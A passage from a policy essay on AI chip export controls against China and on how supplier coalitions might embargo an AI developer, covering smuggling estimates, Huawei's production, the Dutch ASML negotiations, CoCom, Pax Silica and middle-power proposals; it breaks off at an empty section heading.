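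In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which set worldwide controls on AI chip exports. The rule would have exempted 18 countries, kept the effective ban on China and capped sales to most others. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before it took effect. In April the administration had also begun requiring licences for the H20, which stopped sales, but it reversed that decision in July.

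The biggest loosening came in December 2025, when Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS set in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory there had to test the chips. Chips that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

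BIS tightened the controls again in November 2026 with its rule on remote access. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, converted from the BIS units given in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the owner starts renting them to Chinese customers.

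The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Two days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it was no longer shipping H200s to China, without saying why or for how long. At the end of the month, a White House adviser promised tighter controls if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026).

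Meanwhile, Congress was asking how strictly the administration had enforced its own rules. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) covers the questioning of Nvidia's top lawyer on 2 December. According to a committee's summary, Nvidia had shown Alibaba and ByteDance the proposed conditions for H200 sales and passed their edits on to the government. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department accepted any of the edits.

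### Chips China bought legally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban of April 2025. By the usual measure, these chips provided only about 220,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, at about $80,000 each. Real H100s cost about $25,000 each in one of the smuggling cases the paper lists. The rules therefore left a large legal trade in place but made each unit of computing power about three times as expensive. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm to Chinese buyers, because the H20 has fast memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a finished model.

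After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports. Epoch AI found that Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the leading source of new compute in China, at least going by the chips' stated specifications.

Much the same happened with the H200. The American government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but Beijing was slow to let them in. In November, around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

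The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported selling $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ended 25 October, which would be fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. Presumably, either Nvidia sold most of the 600,000 in other quarters or the figure is too high.

Legal imports are a poor measure of what the American controls achieved, because China's government chose to cause part of the country's shortage of compute. For much of 2025 and 2026, it kept out chips that the United States was willing to sell, probably to create a market for domestic ones.

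### Smuggled and rented compute

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure to account for false or exaggerated claims, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives a median of about 700,000.

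The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI's median estimate is that investigators and journalists find about 25% of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. Two cases also account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company, though they trace only $510 million of it to China. In the other, a Singapore cloud company's data centres appear to hold far fewer chips than it imported. The company denies wrongdoing.

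Trade statistics provide some independent support. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so shipments through Malaysia alone could account for over a quarter of the median estimate. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as differences in how the two customs services classify goods.

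Chip smuggling into China seems to have grown quickly. The American think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. Epoch AI's median estimates are 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. The growth came partly from the H20 ban. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months during the ban. A coalition that closes a legal route should therefore expect some of the demand to move to illegal ones.

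Chinese customers could rent chips abroad more easily than they could smuggle them in. BIS ruled in October 2023 that sellers could not export advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether this covered a data centre that rented its chips to Chinese customers. Companies built large data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, assuming it did not. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

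The Institute for Progress estimates that rented compute abroad made up 24% of China's AI computing resources and smuggled chips another 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. On those estimates, nearly half of China's compute came through gaps in the controls. If China had about two million H100-equivalents at home at the end of 2025 and rented the other 24% of its total abroad, the total would be about 2.6 million. That is fairly close to the figure of about 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches by adding up the sources of supply.

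The remote-access rule blocks much of Chinese companies' access to rented compute, if the government enforces it. Nvidia's distributors have reportedly told customers that they will not supply anyone who rents any compute to Chinese companies, which is stricter than the rule requires. The rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share workloads, so a Chinese company could perhaps stay under it by renting smaller amounts at many separate sites. It could not easily train a very large model that way, but it could run AI agents.

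### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips are weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Huawei's total is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. That would still be about half the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025.

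Huawei's latest Ascend chip, the 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap is smaller for some work. The better version of the 950 can move data from memory half as fast as Nvidia's B300, and Epoch AI assumes it costs about half as much, so a buyer who mainly needs memory speed may get equal value from either. Huawei also connects more chips into one system, 384 in a 2025 design compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks. But its software is worse. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

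Manufacturing limits both the quality and the number of China's chips. SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030.

Low yield is a further problem. Rhodium Group cites anonymous reports from early 2025 that SMIC had raised the share of working Ascend chips from 20% to 40%. Huawei has since switched to smaller pieces of silicon, about 400 square millimetres each instead of 665. A defect anywhere can ruin a piece, so smaller ones are more likely to work. If defects occur at random and 40% of the larger pieces work, about 58% of the smaller ones will. SMIC can get more usable silicon from each wafer without improving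 its process, but Huawei has less silicon for each chip.

Memory is currently the tightest limit. In 2025 Huawei's leading chip contained high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK hynix and processors made by TSMC. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled both. In 2026 about half of its chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 older chips use the remaining foreign stock and memory smuggled in 2025, and that another 80,000 use memory smuggled more recently.

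The remaining 990,000 chips have Chinese memory. At half an H100 each, they provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents. More than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 therefore depends on foreign memory. Most of that memory comes from a stock that Epoch AI expects to run out this year.

China's memory makers are expanding, but Nvidia's chips are also improving. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in the supply of usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures give Nvidia about a 100-fold lead, so Huawei would produce around 1% as much computing power. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China makes, that figure would rise to only about 11%.

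Even 1% of Nvidia's output could be a large number of chips, because that output is growing very fast. If it grew 2.5-fold a year from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 1% of it in 2028 would be about 1.4 million. The low percentage can reassure a coalition that wants to keep a lead, but a coalition trying to prevent a takeoff has to worry about the absolute number, because existing chips and a modest annual supply may be enough for a takeoff.

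### How far Chinese models trail

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months. Many of the best open models are Chinese. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that two Chinese models trailed by four to seven months, but this result applies only to cyber tasks.

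The controls could be working even with a gap this small, because Chinese developers can learn from published research and use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both take far fewer resources than discovering the same methods independently, but they don't help a developer overtake the leader, because there has to be a stronger model to learn from.

Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year and the compute used in the largest training runs grows 2.5-fold, so that training becomes about 7.5 times as effective each year. A developer with equally good algorithms but a fifth of the leader's compute would then trail by nearly ten months. If distillation reduced the lag to four months, the developer would still be short of chips, and the shortage would become much more visible if the leader stopped sharing its models or methods.

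Chinese developers have also trained on chips that the controls were supposed to deny them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models. These suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The patterns would not prove smuggling, because a model trained on rented Blackwells in Malaysia should show them too. In either case, the models' quality depends partly on how well the controls were enforced and partly on how many chips China had stockpiled.

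Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, so we can't tell from the four-month gap alone how much difference the controls made. Chinese models might have matched the American ones or even led, in which case the controls set them back at least four months. They might also have trailed by four months anyway, because American companies had more money and an earlier start.

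It is also a poor guide to how many copies of a model each country can run. The largest American technology companies own so much more compute than Chinese companies that they could run an AI research workforce more than ten times as large, even if both had equally good models. This difference could matter more for a takeoff than a few months' lag in quality.

#### DeepSeek

Critics of the controls most often cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, released about four months earlier, and DeepSeek charged about 4% of OpenAI's price. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits better memory management and synthetic data (training data produced by AI systems), and argues that Chinese laboratories are working around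 hardware limits instead of being held back by them.

R1 is good evidence that a developer with relatively few chips can catch up quickly once another has shown that a method works, but much weaker evidence that chips do not matter. OpenAI's price included whatever profit it could make as the only seller of such a model, so the ratio of the two models' prices exaggerates the ratio of their costs. DeepSeek may have bought H800s while they were still legal, though estimates of its stock vary widely. The controls on memory were only seven weeks old when R1 appeared, so R1 cannot show whether they work.

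DeepSeek described its limited access to chips as a significant impediment. Rhodium Group adds that developers with more chips can adopt the same efficient methods and use them to build bigger models. DeepSeek's methods therefore help an embargoed developer do more with its chips, but they also help its rivals unless the developer keeps the methods secret. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a good deal about how it trained the model.

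### Evidence of scarcity

Supporters of the controls say they are working and point to Chinese companies' statements about their shortage of compute, such as DeepSeek's admission. Tencent's president said that the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China". The developer Moonshot AI has reportedly given up a $150 million deal for data centre capacity in Indonesia. Reuters reported that the rule could delay the release of Zhipu AI's next model, planned for November, until early 2027 or later.

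These reports deserve some caution, because companies like to blame delays on outside causes and the rule had been in force for only a few weeks. The prices of smuggled chips are better evidence. Epoch AI notes that they can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay that much, and do without normal support from Nvidia, if domestic chips were nearly as good or easy to get.

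Supporters also expect China's disadvantage in chips to grow. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. Epoch AI's figures support both of their claims about hardware. The gap in models is less certain to widen, since it has stayed small while the gap in chips was already large. *Global Times* cites a CNBC report that the gap in models could widen through 2027 as the United States limits both chips and distillation. A Chinese analyst quoted in the same article expects the gap to last for quite some time.

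### Substitution, revenue and leverage

The most common criticism is that the controls speed up China's efforts to replace American technology. Huawei's founder has thanked Trump for them. The company spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development and is building a supply chain from design to equipment. Chinese companies also now have more software for Huawei's chips, and can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several versions of its Ascend chip.

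The criticism is probably right about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of control. A ban on selling finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how much Huawei can supply. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so extra customers do little to raise its output in the next two years, though they bring in money for research that may raise it later.

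Beijing's behaviour also weakens the criticism. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and H200, the Chinese government still restricted imports and gave domestic chipmakers a protected market, so looser American controls would not have removed the pressure to substitute domestic chips. Rhodium Group wrote in early 2025 that American policymakers had come to accept faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback of the controls. That seems reasonable for an embargo that needs to last two years, but much less so for one that needs to last ten.

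Nvidia has so far absorbed the lost revenue easily. The $2.4 billion it earned from licensed sales to China in the quarter to October was about 2% of its revenue of $115.8 billion. It expects $130 billion in the next quarter without any data centre sales to China, because buyers elsewhere want more chips than it can make. The loss of Chinese sales could become harder to absorb if demand for AI chips fell. Other suppliers, including ASML, have more to lose. The Southeast Asian companies that built data centres for Chinese customers now have to find new customers at short notice.

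The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested, before the remote-access rule, that Washington may have left cloud access open on purpose. Open access let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, protected the market share of American cloud companies, and preserved leverage for later. The argument about leverage is probably the most relevant to a future embargo, because a government can cut off rented compute within minutes but cannot take back chips that have already been sold.

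If rented compute was 24% of China's total, a sudden cut would have set China back by about three and a half months of growth at the 2.5-fold rate. The gradual tightening in November 2026 has removed much of this option. Keeping the option open also had a drawback, because Chinese developers spent three years training models on the rented chips. Waiting was worthwhile only if the United States would really have cut off access at the critical moment. The H200 is a problem for this argument because every one that enters China adds to the installed base, and Washington has no control over it afterwards.

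### From partial controls to a full embargo

Applying the stock equation from the earlier worked example to these figures gives a rough estimate for China. The table starts from a stock of two million H100-equivalents, set to 100 units, and assumes that China's compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year. It keeps the example's 10% loss rate and the increase in research's share of compute from 50% to 90%. It holds domestic production at Huawei's estimated output for 2026 and smuggling, where it continues, at Epoch AI's median for 2025.

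| Case | Units gained each year | Delay in total compute after two years | Delay in research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling continues, and 600,000 H200s enter in the first year | 98, then 68 | 1.1 years | 0.4 years |
| Smuggling continues, no legal imports | 68 | 1.2 years | 0.5 years |
| No smuggled chips, but Huawei still has foreign memory | 44 | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| No smuggled chips and no foreign memory | 25 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

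If an embargo stopped all smuggling and Huawei used up its foreign memory, Chinese research would fall behind by only about a year, roughly twice the delay from a ban on legal sales alone. Both estimates are probably too high, because Huawei's output is growing and other Chinese companies also make AI chips. They leave out rented compute, which a coalition could cut off separately.

A coalition could expect some of what happened after 2022 to recur. Six months' notice of the memory controls let Huawei build a stockpile that helped it through two more years of production, so a coalition that negotiates in public should plan for delays of that length. The rental gap stayed open for three years, although its effects were plain in the trade figures. Close allies also left gaps. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, points out that Japan and the Netherlands never matched some American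 controls, including the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese factories.

The overall size of the effect since 2022 is a much less reliable guide to what a coalition embargo would do. The United States lifted or loosened its rules almost as often as it tightened them, so Chinese companies could usually expect to get chips by some route within a year. If they believed an embargo would last, they might ration compute and cooperate earlier, and Beijing might admit every foreign chip it could still get. The embargo would also end legal sales like those of the H20 and H800, which supported Chinese models through 2024. These changes push in opposite directions, so the record since 2022 cannot establish the size of their combined effect.

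The Chinese case is an even poorer guide to an embargo on the United States. Smugglers who supply China have to get chips from American companies whose government wants to stop the smuggling. If Taiwan and South Korea refused to supply American data centres but kept making Nvidia's chips for other customers, a company in the target country would decide where those chips went. The coalition would have to check every buyer itself or stop making the chips.

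## How a coalition forms and why it might break

An embargo against any target requires several governments to give up valuable sales at the same time. Even the controls on China have gaps, because Japan and the Netherlands did not copy all the American rules. This is partly a collective-action problem. Each supplier country bears the full cost of the sales it gives up, but shares the benefit of a slower rival with every other country, including those that keep selling.

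### Who pays for an embargo

In a hypothetical case, five countries make a component, and each earns $10 billion a year by selling it to the target. A successful embargo would be worth $15 billion a year to each country, so each gains a net $5 billion if all five refuse to sell. But if any one of them can expand production enough to replace the other four, it can earn $50 billion by selling while they refuse. The embargo then fails, and the defector gains a net $40 billion instead of $5 billion. A country that expects another to defect also has no reason to refuse, because it would give up $10 billion in sales for nothing.

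In practice, a defector could rarely replace the other members' supply that quickly. Memory plants and chip factories take years to build, and the best ones already run near full capacity. A country that stayed out might offset only a small part of the embargo's effect. It would still profit from higher prices and get most of the security benefit, and the members might wonder why they should keep bearing the burden for it.

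If one country is instead the only supplier and earns the whole $50 billion, its refusal to sell is enough for the embargo to work. But it would lose $50 billion for a benefit of $15 billion, so the other four would have to pay it at least $35 billion a year to make refusing worthwhile. They could pay that and still come out ahead, because the embargo is worth $60 billion to them. Forming the coalition then depends mainly on agreeing how much they will pay.

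The target can bargain too. If the other four offered the supplier their entire $60 billion, refusing to sell to the target would be worth $75 billion to the supplier, and selling would be worth $50 billion. To win the supplier back, the target would have to make up the $25 billion difference by paying higher prices or threatening that much harm. A government that thought it was close to a decisive advantage would probably be willing to do so. It would also need to persuade only one government, so an irreplaceable supplier is the obvious one to pressure.

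A coalition is sturdier if its members control separate stages of the supply chain, as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea do. Suppose three governments each have a 60% chance of holding firm. If each controls a different stage, only one has to hold firm, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they all make the same component and any of them could replace the others, all three have to hold firm, and the chance falls to 0.6³, or about 22%.

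The 94% figure is too optimistic for a real coalition, since one threat from Washington or Beijing could sway all three governments at once. Embargoes at different stages of the supply chain also take effect at different speeds. If Taiwan defected, a Dutch refusal to sell new lithography machines would hardly reduce the supply of chips within two years.

Members also have to pay for monitoring. MIRI notes that even harmless outsiders need watching, and that the burden is greatest at the beginning, when the coalition has few members to share the work. It is heaviest for small countries, which have less intelligence capacity. Companies bound by the coalition's rules would lose business to less careful competitors abroad, and would lobby their governments to stay out. MIRI proposes that large founding members do much of the early monitoring, which would reduce the burden on countries that join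 later.

### The Dutch lithography case

Few suppliers are as hard to replace as ASML. To find out how much leverage this gives the Netherlands, Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about their governments' negotiations over exports to China. The negotiations concerned ASML's DUV immersion machines, because the Dutch had already stopped exports of the more advanced EUV machines.

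| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and urges allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte; later that month the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands introduces export controls on ASML's three most precise DUV immersion models |
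| September 2023 | The Dutch government grants licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | The United States applies its own controls to less precise ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories |
| October and November 2023 | ASML reportedly ships 37 DUV machines to China |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two of the most precise models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over control of the less precise models |
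| December 2024 | The United States adds controls under the foreign direct product rule |

The former officials broadly agreed that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure. One American said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". Dutch policy at the time aimed more to reduce dependence on Chinese imports than to restrict exports. The controls also threatened a company that spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

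Some evidence suggests that the Dutch had leverage. Washington restricted its own equipment makers first, and Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, called this a "down payment" to allies who wanted America to share the cost. The restrictions also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV machines. After the deal, ASML could still sell to China for another year.

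Dylan finds this evidence weak. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to hold back Chinese chipmaking. The American and Dutch governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a concession won by the Dutch. The Dutch government revoked the extra licences soon after American officials learned of them.

#### The surge before the cut

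China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of DUV immersion sales rose from 26% to 45%. The 37 machines that ASML reportedly shipped in October and November 2023 equal about an eighth of the roughly 300 DUV machines now in China. If an embargo followed the same timetable, half of a two-year warning would pass before the embargo took full effect.

The Dutch government was surprised by the number of machines ASML sold. Rutte reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023, the same month the American commerce secretary also complained to him. A government may therefore join an embargo in good faith while its main company sells as much as the licences permit. The cap on purchases discussed earlier would have prevented most of the surge if both governments had agreed on one in January 2023.

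#### Why the Dutch did not threaten to retaliate

American export controls usually apply to a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a certain share of its value, often 25%. In October 2023 Washington reduced that share to zero for the less precise DUV machines, so a single American part was enough to bring a machine under the controls. This also gave the Dutch some protection from Chinese retaliation, because they could say that Washington had forced them.

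The foreign direct product rule goes further, since it can cover a machine with no American parts. Washington could have used it against ASML from the start, and a former American official called it a "pistol on the table". Some officials worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American components, but the main reason for waiting was Biden's commitment to alliances. Several officials later said they should have moved faster. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

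ASML depends on the United States for more than its light source. It makes EUV machines under an American government licence, its tools for finding defects come from San Jose, and American software went into the design of its chips. If the Netherlands had stopped supplying EUV machines, it would have badly damaged the United States but sacrificed ASML's business. Washington could also have retaliated through finance or security.

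Dylan concludes that a middle power has meaningful leverage only if it meets three conditions. It must control something that the leading power cannot easily replace. Cutting off access must harm the leading power more than it harms the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand escalation for as long as the dispute lasts.

The Netherlands met the first condition but probably not the other two. Taiwan meets the first even more clearly, but it relies heavily on chip sales and depends on the United States for its defence. A group that included the EU, Japan and South Korea would be more likely to withstand escalation than any member alone.

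The Dutch never made a threat, so the interviews cannot show that one would have failed. The dispute was also about sales to China, and the Dutch might have taken greater risks if they had feared an American takeoff, though the United States would probably have pushed much harder too. The case is fairly strong evidence that a lone supplier gives in to Washington in ordinary times, but little evidence of how a group would behave in an emergency. It is encouraging for a US-led coalition against China, because it suggests that Washington can keep reluctant suppliers in line if it acts early.

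### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The longest-running precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western states withheld strategic goods from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its eventual 17 members were Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They had no treaty, but they agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses, and each enforced the lists through its own laws. A government that wanted to sell a listed item needed the consent of all the others.

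Most members had good reasons to stay, since they feared the Soviet Union, relied on American protection and sold relatively little to the Soviet bloc. From 1951, American law also allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the bloc. In terms of the five-country example, members gave up few sales, and the United States both paid and threatened them.

CoCom's embargo weakened whenever members disagreed about the threat. After the Korean War began, CoCom applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain, which wanted the trade, dropped the stricter rules in 1957, and most other members followed. During the thaw of the 1970s, the United States itself asked for more exceptions than any other member.

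In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine of Japan delivered large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard between 1982 and 1984, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The most advanced machines could cut ship propellers by moving along nine axes at once. The companies got export licences by describing much simpler equipment. An employee of a Japanese trading company that helped with the sale reported it to CoCom at the end of 1985, and the affair became public in 1987.

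American officials said that the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter and that restoring the U.S. Navy's lead would cost billions of dollars. The contract for the most advanced machines was worth about $17 million. The extent of the harm is disputed, because Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter and companies in other CoCom countries, including France, had sold the Soviet Union similar machines. Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and Japan tightened its export law.

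The shipyard had its first machines for about three years before anyone reported them. That delay is the most worrying part of the case for a compute embargo, because a coalition with two years' warning would have less time than that in total. Undetected sales of chipmaking equipment would do the most lasting damage, because the machines last so long.

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, lets each member decide on its own exports and gives no member a veto over the others' exports. A coalition against an AI developer would therefore need to build a new body or work through a smaller group. Its members would also have much more trade to lose than CoCom's did, since almost every possible member trades heavily with both China and the United States.

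### Pax Silica and the American offer

Pax Silica is the nearest thing to a new CoCom. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished chips, and by September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, its aims are joint projects, export controls and less reliance on adversaries. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, but the framework is not binding, so it lacks CoCom's most important rule, which let one member block another's sale.

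Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* adds that 35 governments signed a looser American statement on AI cooperation in June 2026. A month later, 29 countries founded China's rival organisation. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese group.

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the State Department warns the 35 signatories that they cannot combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when the department would send it, and the department declined to comment.

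The draft letter does not name China, and Brookings argues that its wording is broad enough to cover a group of middle powers unconnected to Beijing. If so, Washington could treat even the first steps towards a counter-coalition as a breach. The letter would be a weak deterrent by itself, because a country expelled from Pax Silica would lose only investment opportunities and some goodwill. But Brookings also notes that Japan, South Korea and the EU tend to follow American frameworks when they have none of their own.

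Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to an embargo at a closed lunch with heads of government during the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026. He called for cooperation on trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and on "structured access" to the most advanced models. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes this account to an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC. Axios' *New global order* (2026) separately confirmed that Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over advanced AI.

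The United States could compensate allies for the sales they give up by offering them access to its models, which few others can match. OpenAI's head of global affairs made a similar connection after the lunch, describing common safety standards as a way for countries to keep their access to the best models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Canada's prime minister reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, but the leaders made no binding commitments. Amodei has a commercial interest in the plan, since it would bring his company customers and hold back its Chinese competitors.

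### When Washington cut off foreign users

Amodei's audience had just seen how quickly such access can end. On 12 June, five days before the lunch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

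Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm that day and gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The government later lifted the controls.

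Organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their computer systems. Euronews (2026) wrote that the order confirmed European fears that the Americans could shut off their best technology at any moment. EU officials accepted the need to manage the risks of such models but objected to discrimination against trusted partners.

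The order gave middle powers a motive to seek leverage of their own, but they first asked for better treatment. Within days, G7 representatives were discussing access for "trusted partners" with the US commerce secretary, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The partners could be countries or companies. The EU joined Pax Silica later that month, after France initially opposed it. Several governments are also spending heavily to depend less on American technology, as the G7 Research Group notes, but that will take years.

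A system of trusted partners would also make a counter-coalition harder to hold together. Washington can grant access to one country and refuse it to another, so each government has a reason to seek a separate deal before its neighbours do.

### Trading chips for access

Tom Davidson's plan, published by Forethought, aims to make middle powers strong enough to insist on access to AI. He thinks they should demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. He hopes this would keep them economically relevant, because AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled workers and established suppliers, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain would go to their customers.

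Most of his methods are friendly. Middle powers could host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in those companies, and support American foreign policy. They would back these offers with a threat to supply China instead. He also wants the middle powers to press for a superintelligence that would refuse to help the United States crush them. He admits that a truly binding safeguard would require Washington to hand over power permanently to an AI, and that other countries would find the safeguard very hard to verify.

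The threat to switch sides is more plausible than it was a few years ago, because the best Chinese models now trail American ones by only months. But Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, so China may be no more reliable a supplier than the United States. Washington could also use the foreign direct product rule to forbid many of the sales to China, as it did with ASML's sales. A middle power would have to be willing to defy that rule for its threat to be credible.

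### A coalition without the superpowers

A draft agreement from November 2025 is meant to let middle powers prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. Its drafters think middle powers otherwise have little choice but to ally with one superpower and hope it respects their independence after it wins. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside a verification system, and imports of AI services from those countries.

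The penalties for dangerous AI research outside that system would escalate in four steps: stricter export controls, targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence. The drafters would set the red lines and penalties in advance, so that all members act together and the target knows what to expect. Acting together would also spread any retaliation across the whole group.

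The agreement would take effect only when its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. This sensibly addresses the fear of acting alone, because no country gives up sales or provokes a superpower until enough others have signed. It does less to reduce the temptation to defect afterwards. In the five-country example, a government could sign, wait for the embargo to begin, and then take over the others' sales.

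The population condition may be harder to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada together produce more than a quarter of world GDP at market exchange rates, but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India, or about four other populous countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Neither condition concerns chips, so the agreement could take effect without Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. Its members could then close a large market to the target but would have little computing hardware to withhold.

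The drafters hope that each new member would make staying out more damaging, so that more countries join. Eventually one superpower might join to weaken the other. The superpower that was behind would have more reason to join, since it would be giving up a race it expected to lose. If China were behind and joined, it and the middle powers would together embargo the United States, but China would first have to accept inspection of its own AI research.

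### A coalition led by both superpowers

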